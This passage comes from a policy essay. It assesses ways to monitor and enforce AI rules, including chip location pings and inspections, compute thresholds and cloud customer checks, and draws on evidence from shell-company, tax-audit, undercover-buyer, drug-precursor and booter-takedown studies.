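The most thorough comparison of ways to locate chips is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its three researchers assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner in a late October interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that they had reviewed physical, video and mail-in inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate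 or hard to verify.

How well mail-in inspections would work is open to dispute. BIS would pick chips at random by serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to the nearest American embassy or consulate. The deadline is meant to leave too little time to fetch a chip from another country. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, the same rating they give physical inspection, and sampling statistics support them. Suppose a customer has secretly sent 5% of a large order to China. If BIS asks for 20 chips at random, the chance that at least one of them is missing is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it asks for 60, the chance is about 95%. The calculation assumes that embassy staff can tell the requested chip from a substitute, and Avellar and Grunewald concede that staff would need training and equipment to do so. CSET's doubts about security presumably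 concern this kind of problem.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to choose between the two remaining methods, pings and physical inspections. For each scenario, it modelled what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Once the servers and software exist, checking one more chip by ping costs almost nothing, whereas every inspection requires people to travel to the site. CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections.

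The result is a ranking by value for money. It doesn't show what share of smuggled chips a ping system would catch, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert. Feldgoise compares smuggling to an iceberg. If the known schemes moved 100,000 chips, the total is 200,000 if half of all smuggling is hidden and a million if 90% is. Running more scenarios can't narrow that range, because the modellers have to assume the hidden share.

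A simulation of this kind also can't show how smugglers will react. Location verification would force them to spend money on evading it, and some might give up, but Feldgoise calls the size of that effect "unknowable". In terms of Becker's formula, CSET has good evidence about the cheapest way to raise the probability of detection, but not about how far it would rise or how many people would then stop. CSET says the mechanisms have significant shortcomings that "have received insufficient attention to date". Overall, it judges that pings would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a price that is feasible but not trivial.

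Estimates of that cost have risen. In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald put the software alone at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Both sums are tiny compared with a large chipmaker's profits. Because BIS is short of money and staff, Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters or accredited private auditors do much of the checking.

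Physical inspections are needed to supplement pings, but inspectors are fallible too. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro, who allegedly staged an inspection to hide that servers had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald would use pings as a continuous first check and send inspectors when something looked wrong. The ping record would give those inspectors something to compare the site with. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that "any single point of control will be circumvented", and combining pings with inspections is a reasonable response.

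### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would direct the US government to require such a mechanism on exported AI chips. The chip industry has fought it. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

The weakest of the industry's objections is that chip tracking is infeasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's people had told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster co-sponsors the bill, and Nvidia never put the remark in writing, but the company has publicly confirmed that it is developing location verification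 based on communication delays. It is fairer to object that this method is untested, since nobody has tried it on a large population of chips whose owners wanted to defeat it.

Nvidia has also objected to "kill switches" and backdoors in its products. *The Chip Security Act*, a page from the CAIS Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, says the bill's text cannot be read as requiring kill switches or any other mechanism that might hinder a chip's functioning. That answers the objection to this bill, but Nvidia's worry about later laws has some basis. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he wants a stricter law next year, under which an advanced chip would need a licence before it could connect.

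Hoefer (2025), a government-relations strategist in Washington, argues more convincingly in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American firm, or it might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and a location ping can't distinguish the two. Hoefer also fears that hackers would target the tracking system itself, and that lawful companies would bear the costs while smugglers carried on as before. This last concern is the backfire argument again, and it's hard to reconcile with the low cost estimates, though a company that had to investigate thousands of false alarms might disagree.

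The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. On 8 December the negotiated text of the annual defence bill included it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported on 9 December that both chambers still had to hold final votes.

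The Chip Security Act might not lead to pings even if it passes. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) finds that the version the committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose from about four options, including pings and "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that predictable inspections give smugglers time to hide evidence. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. If the final law keeps these terms, it could produce either a working ping network by the end of 2027 or a schedule of announced visits. CSET recommends letting companies choose at first among methods that meet its four criteria, and allowing BIS to mandate the best ones after a trial period.

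### Counting operations

Regulators can also monitor how much compute goes into a model. Training consists of an enormous number of simple arithmetical operations, and a training-compute threshold is the number above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations. California's law uses 10²⁶, as did a US executive order until the government revoked it in January 2025. Developers can estimate the number before they start training, long before anyone can test what the model can do. Very few organisations can afford that much computation, so the rule leaves out nearly everyone else.

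It works as a monitoring tool only as long as dangerous models need that much compute, and they need less every year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, developers can reach the same level of capability each year with a sixth of the operations. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take

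10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

two years from now, which is well below the European threshold as well as the Californian one. The rate is uncertain. Rahman uses an older estimate of threefold a year, which would bring the figure down only to about 10²⁵, right at the European line. Chips are also getting cheaper, by a factor of about 1.37 a year for the same computing speed. Combined with the sixfold estimate, that would cut the cost of reaching a given capability about 68-fold in two years, so a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $1.5 million.

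A training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations no longer picks out the most capable AI systems, even among companies that report honestly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic had used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated the models' training compute, so a regulator who relied on their estimates might have thought these models were above the threshold. A malicious developer would not necessarily have Anthropic's methods, however, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

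*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds that much of a model's ability now comes from how people use it after training. A model can do better if it works longer on each problem, or if somebody connects it to tools and lets it act as an agent. Developers can also compress capable models until they run on consumer hardware. None of the threshold rules Ansari reviews counts the compute used to run a model. Ansari concludes that thresholds remain useful as a first screen but can't be the whole regime, which seems right. Regulators could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but it would then cover more and more developers, many of them harmless.

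Rahman's study found that a determined developer could evade the existing and proposed thresholds at extra cost. His simulator rests on published experiments much smaller than the training runs it models, so the exact costs are uncertain, especially for the largest runs. He recommends four countermeasures and gives his own assessment of how effective each would be:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states |
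|---|---|---|
| Register of chips with location verification | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Registration rules that count chips' memory as well as their speed | Medium | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |

Whistleblowers could help expose AI developers who evade the rules, much as Ayres and Braithwaite observed nursing-home staff tipping off inspectors. Large-scale evasion takes more people than an honest project of the same size, and any of them might talk. Rahman takes as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill to do something similar for chip smuggling. Such a scheme could start at once because it needs no new hardware, but a US reward is unlikely to reach engineers in another government's secret programme.

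No countermeasure in the table gets a "high" rating against states. Rahman thinks that all of them together, combined with ordinary intelligence work, would make even a state's covert training detectable again. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, not output from the simulator.

### Asking cloud customers who they are

A developer who rents compute doesn't have to buy or hide chips. Koonin's determined developer needed only a credit card and a cloud account. The obvious response is to make cloud companies run know-your-customer checks, as banks already do. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for the US government to require these checks for advanced AI development. Heim and colleagues later suggested that cloud companies also keep records, verify what customers told them and cut off those who broke the rules.

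Checks by cloud companies work best for large training runs. A customer who wants thousands of chips for two months is important enough that the company can spend a few days investigating them. It can compare the stated purpose with the customer's line of business, and it should notice if a furniture importer orders enough compute to train a frontier model. Small jobs are much harder to check. People who only use a model send enormous numbers of short requests, many of them from software, and examining each one would seriously intrude on their privacy.

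Avellar and Grunewald rate stricter customer checks as moderately effective for chip sales. Sellers can use specialised platforms that search corporate filings for concealed owners, and US guidance already tells exporters not to "self-blind", for instance by discouraging customers from discussing their plans. But a check at the time of sale doesn't cover what happens later. They give a low rating to comparing a buyer's declared purpose with its business. For cloud companies, they suggest auditing how much compute each customer receives. They rate these audits as moderately effective, but nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. US export rules don't currently cover access through the cloud, so exporters' duties to check buyers would not automatically extend to customers who rent compute.

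Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement at the stage when people use models. He found that major providers already run the underlying technology for 15 of them. A second rater scored seven of the 20, giving five the same score as Ansari and differing by one point on the other two. The technology mostly works when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. Ansari judged no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

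### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Simulations of chips and training runs do not extend to the harm that governance is supposed to prevent. The Forecasting Research Institute studied one such harm in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) to estimate the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in a given year. They gave estimates for the world as it was, for a world in which AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and for that second world with safeguards.

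The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% initially and at 1.5% once AI reached that level. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept the capable models proprietary and protected them against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and if governments required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. On these figures, the safeguards would remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points that AI had added. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14% without them and 4% with them.

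This forecast strongly supports the view that governance can affect bad actors by working through gatekeepers. The experts assumed that AI companies and DNA sellers would refuse to help would-be attackers, not that the attackers themselves would obey any rules. But the estimate depends on the capable models staying proprietary. If anyone can download equally capable open-weight models, half of the package is gone and the 0.4% figure no longer applies.

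It is hard to know how far to trust the panel's numbers, because the panel has no record of AI-enabled epidemics to learn from and events will rarely prove it wrong. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97% if the true annual risk is 0.3%, and about 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore favour the lower estimate by odds of only 1.13 to 1, even though the higher estimate is five times as large. The effect of the safeguards is even harder to check, because nobody can observe the same decade with and without them.

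One of the study's questions was answered early, and the panel got it wrong. Most of the experts expected AI to match the team of virologists only after 2030, but when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model in the spring of 2025, they found that it already had. The experts misjudged the pace of AI, and they may be much better judges of laboratories and DNA suppliers. Their 0.4% is still a belief about how well gatekeepers would perform. Researchers can place dangerous orders to test whether DNA suppliers actually refuse them.

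## Experiments that test gatekeepers and penalties

The largest experiments on whether gatekeepers turn away suspicious customers involve firms that set up shell companies. A shell company has no staff and makes nothing, but it can hold a bank account and own property. Most are legal and harmless. Criminals use them because an investigator who traces dirty money to a shell company may be unable to find out who owns it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, therefore wants authorities to be able to trace every company to its real owner. In practice, this depends on the firms that set up companies, which should collect proof of identity from their clients. Some researchers want cloud companies to run the same know-your-customer check.

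### Shopping for a shell company

For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. The emails requested a confidential company and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm would need. The control email came from a consultant in one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand.

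Other versions added details that should have made a firm more careful. In one, the consultant came from a very corrupt country and worked in government procurement. In another, he came from a country such as Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities, a combination that international guidelines treat as a warning sign of terrorist financing. Further versions cited FATF's rules, mentioned penalties for breaking them, or offered extra money for confidentiality. Findley and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so any difference in responses too large to be chance must come from the wording.

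In about a quarter of their replies, the firms asked for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID. They accepted weaker proof in about as many, turned the customer down in 27%, and offered to set up a company without any identification in 22%.

Most of the emails got no reply. Some firms might have been refusing by not answering, so the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless message that only asked whether they were still in business. More than 90% of the firms that had never replied ignored that message too, so caution explains little of the silence.

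To compare customers, the researchers used a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer has to contact before one offers an untraceable company. It equals one divided by the share of emails that get such an offer. In the international sample that share was 8.4%, which gives a count of about 12. The main versions of the email produced these results there, as shares of all emails sent:

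| Email | Firm offered a company without ID | Firm asked for certified ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Signs of corruption | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Cites the rules | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Cites the rules and penalties | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| Offers extra money | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

Signs of corruption made no real difference to how often firms offered an untraceable company. Firms offered one less often when they saw signs of terrorist financing, which raised the Dodgy Shopping Count from 11.5 to 18.5. They also asked the apparent terrorist for identification less often, which worries Findley and colleagues, but this seems to be mainly because fewer firms replied. Among those that replied, 37% asked him for certified ID, compared with 34% for the control customer. Mostly, firms ignored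 him, which denied him a company as effectively as a refusal would but gave the police no information.

Citing the rules had no effect, so ignorance of them is probably not the main problem. Threatening FATF penalties had a small effect that could be due to chance. In a separate sample of 1,722 American firms, however, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) cut the share offering an untraceable company from 11.1% to 7.6%. Under Becker's model, this may be because the IRS can investigate an American firm, whereas FATF deals with governments. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, found that one group, firms in tax havens, did respond to international law.

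Tax havens were generally surprisingly strict. A customer had to contact about 25 firms in tax havens before one offered an untraceable company, compared with about 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich countries. Only 10 of the 1,722 American firms asked for notarised identification. The United States did not license or regulate such firms, while several countries that did had near-perfect records.

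The records of single countries are weak evidence. The ranking includes places that received as few as 25 emails, and if 4% of emails normally get an untraceable offer, a place that received 25 would have a 36% chance of making no such offers. The gap between tax havens and rich countries as groups is harder to attribute to chance. However, nobody assigned regulation to countries at random, and the havens had been under heavy foreign pressure to reform.

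Findley, Nielson and Sharman repeated the experiment in 2020–21, after a decade of new rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports preliminary results. A customer needed about 10 attempts, down from 11. The share of emails that led to a request for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, while refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The pool of firms had changed, so this doesn't prove that compliance got worse, but there was no sign of improvement.

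Public registers of company owners were a popular reform in that decade. Owners must declare themselves on these registers but need not prove anything. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022), a report for the World Bank and the United Nations, concluded that ownership rules "do not enforce themselves".

Banks were not much more discerning. The same three researchers set up 12 real shell companies and requested accounts from about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals and more unanswered requests. But Findley, Nielson and Sharman concluded in *Banking bad?* (2024) that banks overall barely distinguished between risky and safe customers.

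It also made no difference to the banks whether a company said its annual revenue was $500,000 or $30 million. This fits poorly with the theory of gatekeepers, in which a company weighs the profit from a customer against the expected fine. Findley and colleagues suggest that banks may simply follow habits and standard procedures. If cloud companies behave the same way, larger fines will achieve little unless they change the procedures that sales staff follow.

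### Income that somebody else reports

A tax return is a small-scale example of a compliance-based rule, because the state asks people to declare something they would gain by hiding. For some kinds of income, a third party also reports to the state, as employers do for wages.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, compared the two kinds of income with the help of the Danish tax authorities. The authorities thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 tax filers and did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people from both halves.

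The audits found that evasion was "close to zero" on income that third parties reported, but "substantial" on income that people reported themselves. This is the cleanest available test of self-reporting against independent monitoring, because both kinds of income fell under the same tax authority, in the same country and year, and faced the same auditors. The main difference was whether a third party had reported the income. The authorities chose people at random, so the audits covered ordinary taxpayers and not just those who already looked suspicious.

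The result also counts against the idea that Danes pay their taxes because they are unusually honest, since general honesty should have kept evasion low on both kinds of income. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary of an earlier version of the study, attributes the low overall rate of evasion more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat.

People were not randomly assigned a type of income, though. Those who are more willing to cheat may prefer to work for themselves, which would exaggerate the effect of third-party reporting. Auditors also presumably miss some undeclared cash, most of which would be income people report themselves, and this likely biases the estimate in the other direction.

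The threatening letters raised revenue too, because they made people think detection was more likely. People evaded almost no tax on third-party-reported income, so the extra revenue presumably came from self-reported income. Threats therefore help somewhat when the state relies on self-reporting, but much less when it has independent reports.

A developer's legally required report on its own training runs is like the self-reported part of a tax return. A chip seller's delivery records and a cloud company's usage logs are more like an employer's wage report, because they come from a third party. These records are useful only if the third party is honest, and a reseller in a smuggling scheme may lie along with the buyer. Someone who alters an open-weight model on his own computer is more like a worker paid in cash, because there may be no third party to report him.

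### A warning on the screen

Taxpayers are mostly law-abiding, but criminologists have also run experiments on people who were already breaking the law. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (David Maimon and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments on computers set up solely for hackers to attack. Once an intruder got in, some of the computers displayed a warning banner and others did not. The first experiment used 86 computers and recorded 1,058 intrusions. The second used 502 and recorded 3,768.

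The banner made intrusions significantly shorter, but it did not make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, where a threat leads offenders to limit their crime without giving it up. The banner did less to shorten repeat visits on computers with a lot of bandwidth, which are presumably more valuable to a hacker.

Shorter intrusions are not necessarily less harmful. In a later experiment, which the Crime and Justice Research Alliance summarises, a banner had no significant effect on whether intruders looked around the system or changed its file permissions.

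The warning banner is a fair test of a threat without visible enforcement, since it did not raise the chance of arrest. Nagin found that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of punishment, so the banner should have had little effect. The licence terms of an open-weight model are a similar warning. A malicious developer receives them after he has the file, and reading them does not change his chance of being detected.

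Maimon thinks the findings apply to most computers, according to START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. He makes an exception for government and financial networks, because they attract more sophisticated hackers. The findings probably don't apply to people who try to steal the weights of a leading AI model either.

### Undercover buyers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for the US Congress, has tested a licensing system by posing as a bad actor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and state agencies license buyers of radioactive materials. Hospitals use these materials to treat cancer, but a terrorist could put them in a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter them.

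In 2007, PBS reported, GAO's investigators ordered enough material to contaminate a city block, then cancelled before delivery. The NRC made improvements, and in 2015 GAO tried again with three invented companies. GAO reported the next year that the controls had stopped two of them, but the third had obtained a licence and commitments from sellers to supply a dangerous quantity. The controls seem to have improved, but three attempts are too few to measure by how much. A system that stopped only half of all such applicants would stop at least two out of three half the time.

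A third investigation, GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), showed that checks on sales of radioactive material could fail. Investigators bought material from two American sellers, and this time the sellers delivered it. They did not try to buy the two most dangerous categories because the checks on those were stricter, according to Physics Today, so the test covered only the weaker checks.

In December 2022 the NRC's staff proposed a rule to tighten checks on smaller quantities. By April 2024 the NRC was describing what that rule "would have" done, which suggests that the proposal had stalled. GAO later described the agency as "unwilling or unable" to fix the weaknesses and suggested that Congress might have to order it to do so. In April 2026 the NRC proposed new security rules in *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026), but they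 concern the two most dangerous categories of material, which GAO had not tried to buy in 2022. The final rules are due on 31 March 2027, according to a timeline by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

Researchers at MIT also covertly tested DNA-synthesis companies, and most filled orders that careful screening should have stopped.

American rules on screening synthetic DNA orders are unsettled. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 the White House required anyone with a federal grant for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened orders, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House that it was still unclear whether they had. The Congressional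 Research Service couldn't find out either, according to a July account by Legis1 (2026).

A Senate bill would require companies to screen both orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. AEI notes that it also provides for audits and adversarial tests. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in January 2026, and AIP's tracking page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action since. The experts who expected safeguards to make a catastrophic epidemic much less likely assumed that governments would require screening, so their forecast does not describe current conditions in the United States.

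### From shell companies to chips

The academics and government investigators who tested the gatekeepers risked very little if a seller called the police, so they may have made attempts that would frighten a real criminal. The shell-company researchers also stopped once they had an offer, while a real buyer would still have had to pay and might have run into another check. Both differences could make the experiments overstate how often criminals succeed. But the shell-company emails were crude on purpose, which could have the opposite effect, since a competent money launderer would not say that he works in procurement in a corrupt country and wants secrecy. The experiments are good evidence of how gatekeepers treat strangers, but they don't show what share of criminals succeed.

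Few of the subjects were fanatics, which limits what we can infer from the Danish letters about a cult or a lone attacker. This matters less for the gatekeeper experiments, because their subjects were ordinary businesses, and chip sellers are ordinary businesses too.

The number of sellers may matter more than either of these differences. Thousands of firms set up companies, so a refused customer can email another. At the rates in the experiment, and if firms decide independently, the control customer needs 26 emails for a 90% chance of getting an untraceable company. The apparent terrorist needs 42, so the firms' extra caution makes him send 16 more. If only five firms existed, the same caution would leave him with a 24% chance of ever finding a willing one. A developer who has to buy directly from a leading chip designer is close to the five-firm case, while one who can use any of a long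 list of resellers is closer to the case with thousands of firms.

Identity checks can work, despite the failures. Firms in Jersey and the United States were subject to the same international standard and received the same kinds of email, and the firms in Jersey never offered an untraceable company. Developing countries also did better than rich ones, so the checks can't be very expensive. Findley and colleagues blame the poor results in rich countries on unwillingness to enforce the rules.

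For a forecast about AI, though, unwillingness is nearly as bad as impossibility. GAO was still getting past the checks 15 years after its first test, and a decade of new ownership rules did not make untraceable companies harder to buy. Know-your-customer rules for chips and cloud computing would probably begin with similar weaknesses, which the companies' compliance reports would not reveal. Undercover orders could reveal them while taking little of the companies' time. Findley and colleagues estimate that each of their emails took a firm three to five minutes to answer.

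## What happened when other illicit trades were policed

Undercover tests show whether a seller will turn a stranger away, but not what happens to an illegal trade once sellers refuse. Natural experiments, in which a raid or a new law suddenly changes conditions for people already breaking the law, can help show this. Researchers compare the results with places or products the change did not affect, or with what the earlier trend would have predicted. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, because something else may have changed at the same time.

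### Cutting off the drug labs

A small illegal laboratory can make methamphetamine only if it has ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of ordinary cold medicines. Both chemicals are precursors, meaning they become part of the finished drug. Making them takes a large industrial plant, so production is concentrated.

In mid-1995 the US government shut down suppliers who were diverting methamphetamine precursors to illegal laboratories. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied what happened next in California. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, admissions for drug treatment fell by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, so a general shift in drug use or hospital record-keeping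 is unlikely to explain these declines.

The market recovered quickly. The price rise lasted only four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. If admissions halved at once and then climbed back steadily, the closures prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

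It is hard to say how much of this the closures caused, because a federal law that restricted ephedrine tablets and increased oversight of suppliers took effect in the same year. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025), a systematic review, counts the law and the closures as separate successes. But Californian hospital admissions fell by 48% in the study of the law and by 50% in the study of the closures, so both studies almost certainly measured the same fall.

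Producers also got around each new law by switching to precursor products it didn't cover, according to *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013). A 1988 law covered precursors in bulk powder but not in tablets. Later laws covered tablets but exempted cold medicines in blister packs.

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of the cold medicines themselves. They limited how much a customer could buy, most required identification, and 24 made shops keep a logbook of buyers. The states acted at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that had a law with states that did not have one yet. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. But the rate of positive drug tests in workplaces and hospitals did not change significantly, and neither did drug arrests.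 Users apparently turned to other sources, which criminologists call displacement, and imports from Mexico rose at about the same time.

Displacement may have been incomplete. Giommoni and colleagues' review includes a later study by Freylejer and Orr, who estimated that the restrictions more than doubled the cost of producing the drug in the United States. Imports offset 62% to 83% of the price rise that would otherwise have followed, but prices still rose by 30% to 55%, most in the areas farthest from the Mexican border. By contrast, Dobkin and colleagues had found no rise in price after adjusting for purity.

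The effects of at least one control seem to have lasted for years. In 2006 the United States restricted sodium permanganate, which cocaine producers could use instead of potassium permanganate, a chemical that was already controlled. The price of cocaine doubled. The share of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32%, with little or no recovery over eight years of data. Heroin and marijuana use did not change. The restriction may have left producers with fewer alternatives. But national trends have many causes, and Giommoni and colleagues judged that outside events posed a high risk of distorting the results in 7 of the 26 studies they reviewed.

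The Czech Republic tightened its rules on methamphetamine precursors in 2009, when small laboratories dominated the market. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* finds no clear fall in arrests or poisonings afterwards, but growing involvement by organised crime. Small producers are presumably the easiest to cut off, and larger groups can take over their customers.

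The illicit fentanyl trade is the most recent case and may turn out to be the most important. American deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and the annual rate then fell by more than a third by the end of 2024. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026), Kasey Vangelov and colleagues use official data and Reddit discussions among drug users to argue that a major disruption in supply, possibly caused by Chinese government action, contributed to the fall. Co-author Jonathan Caulkins points out in the University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop* that deaths also fell in Canada, which had followed very different policies, so a change in American treatment or policing would not easily explain the decline in both countries.

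The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that a shortage may have played a part but thinks Vangelov and colleagues give Chinese controls too much credit. It notes that precursors also come from India and Myanmar and that traffickers can switch to other opioids. It also cites a forthcoming paper by Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, who suggest that overdoses during the pandemic killed many of the most vulnerable users, leaving fewer people at high risk. These explanations are compatible, and nobody has worked out how much of the fall each accounts for.

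### Websites that come back overnight

A booter is a website that attacks other people's internet connections. For $10 or $20 a month, a customer can name targets, and the booter will flood them with traffic until they go offline. Police believe that most customers are minors, and a common use is to knock an opponent out of an online game.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, counted attacks with the help of decoy machines that attackers tried to exploit. They estimated how many attacks to expect each week, given the trend and the season, and looked for periods when the actual number was much lower. Five such periods matched known events:

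| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
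| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |

The last column shows the size of each fall multiplied by how long it lasted. Even the longest-lasting intervention prevented only about four weeks' worth of attacks, or 7.5% of a year's total.

Collier and colleagues looked for the drops first and then matched them to events, which raises the risk that some matches are coincidences. But the attack totals that booters publish to attract customers fell at the same times. The differences between countries also make sense. The seizure of Webstresser had clear effects in the United States and several European countries but not in Russia, as one would expect from Russia's approach to extradition. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks more than doubled for about four weeks, presumably in revenge.

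The most durable effect came after an FBI agent spoke by phone with the owner of HackForums, a large forum for hackers, following a series of arrests and record-breaking attacks. The owner closed the section where booters advertised, and customers then had more trouble finding a booter that worked. Because the owner acted as a gatekeeper, the FBI did not have to catch the booters' operators to get this result.

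Sentencing had less reliable effects. The Mirai case preceded the largest fall in the table, but other police actions happened around the same time, and the fall varied widely between countries. Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about court cases has no consistent effect on attacks.

From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show adverts to young people in the UK who searched for booters, which carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The adverts warned that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American ones grew faster than before. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues think they worked because newcomers wrongly believed that using a booter was more or less legal. Such adverts would do little to deter a malicious developer who knowingly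 breaks the law.

Payment companies may have had more influence over people who were already customers. Brunt and colleagues, cited by Collier and colleagues, found that only 11% of vDOS customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin after PayPal closed accounts linked to booters. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

In December 2022 police in several countries mounted a much larger operation, seizing the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating, and setting up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, found that 25 of the 48 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Attacks fell by 20% to 40%, but for no more than about six weeks, and part of the fall may have been a normal Christmas dip. When police seized 11 booters the following May, nine of them for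 the second time, all 11 returned and the seizures had no clear effect on attacks.

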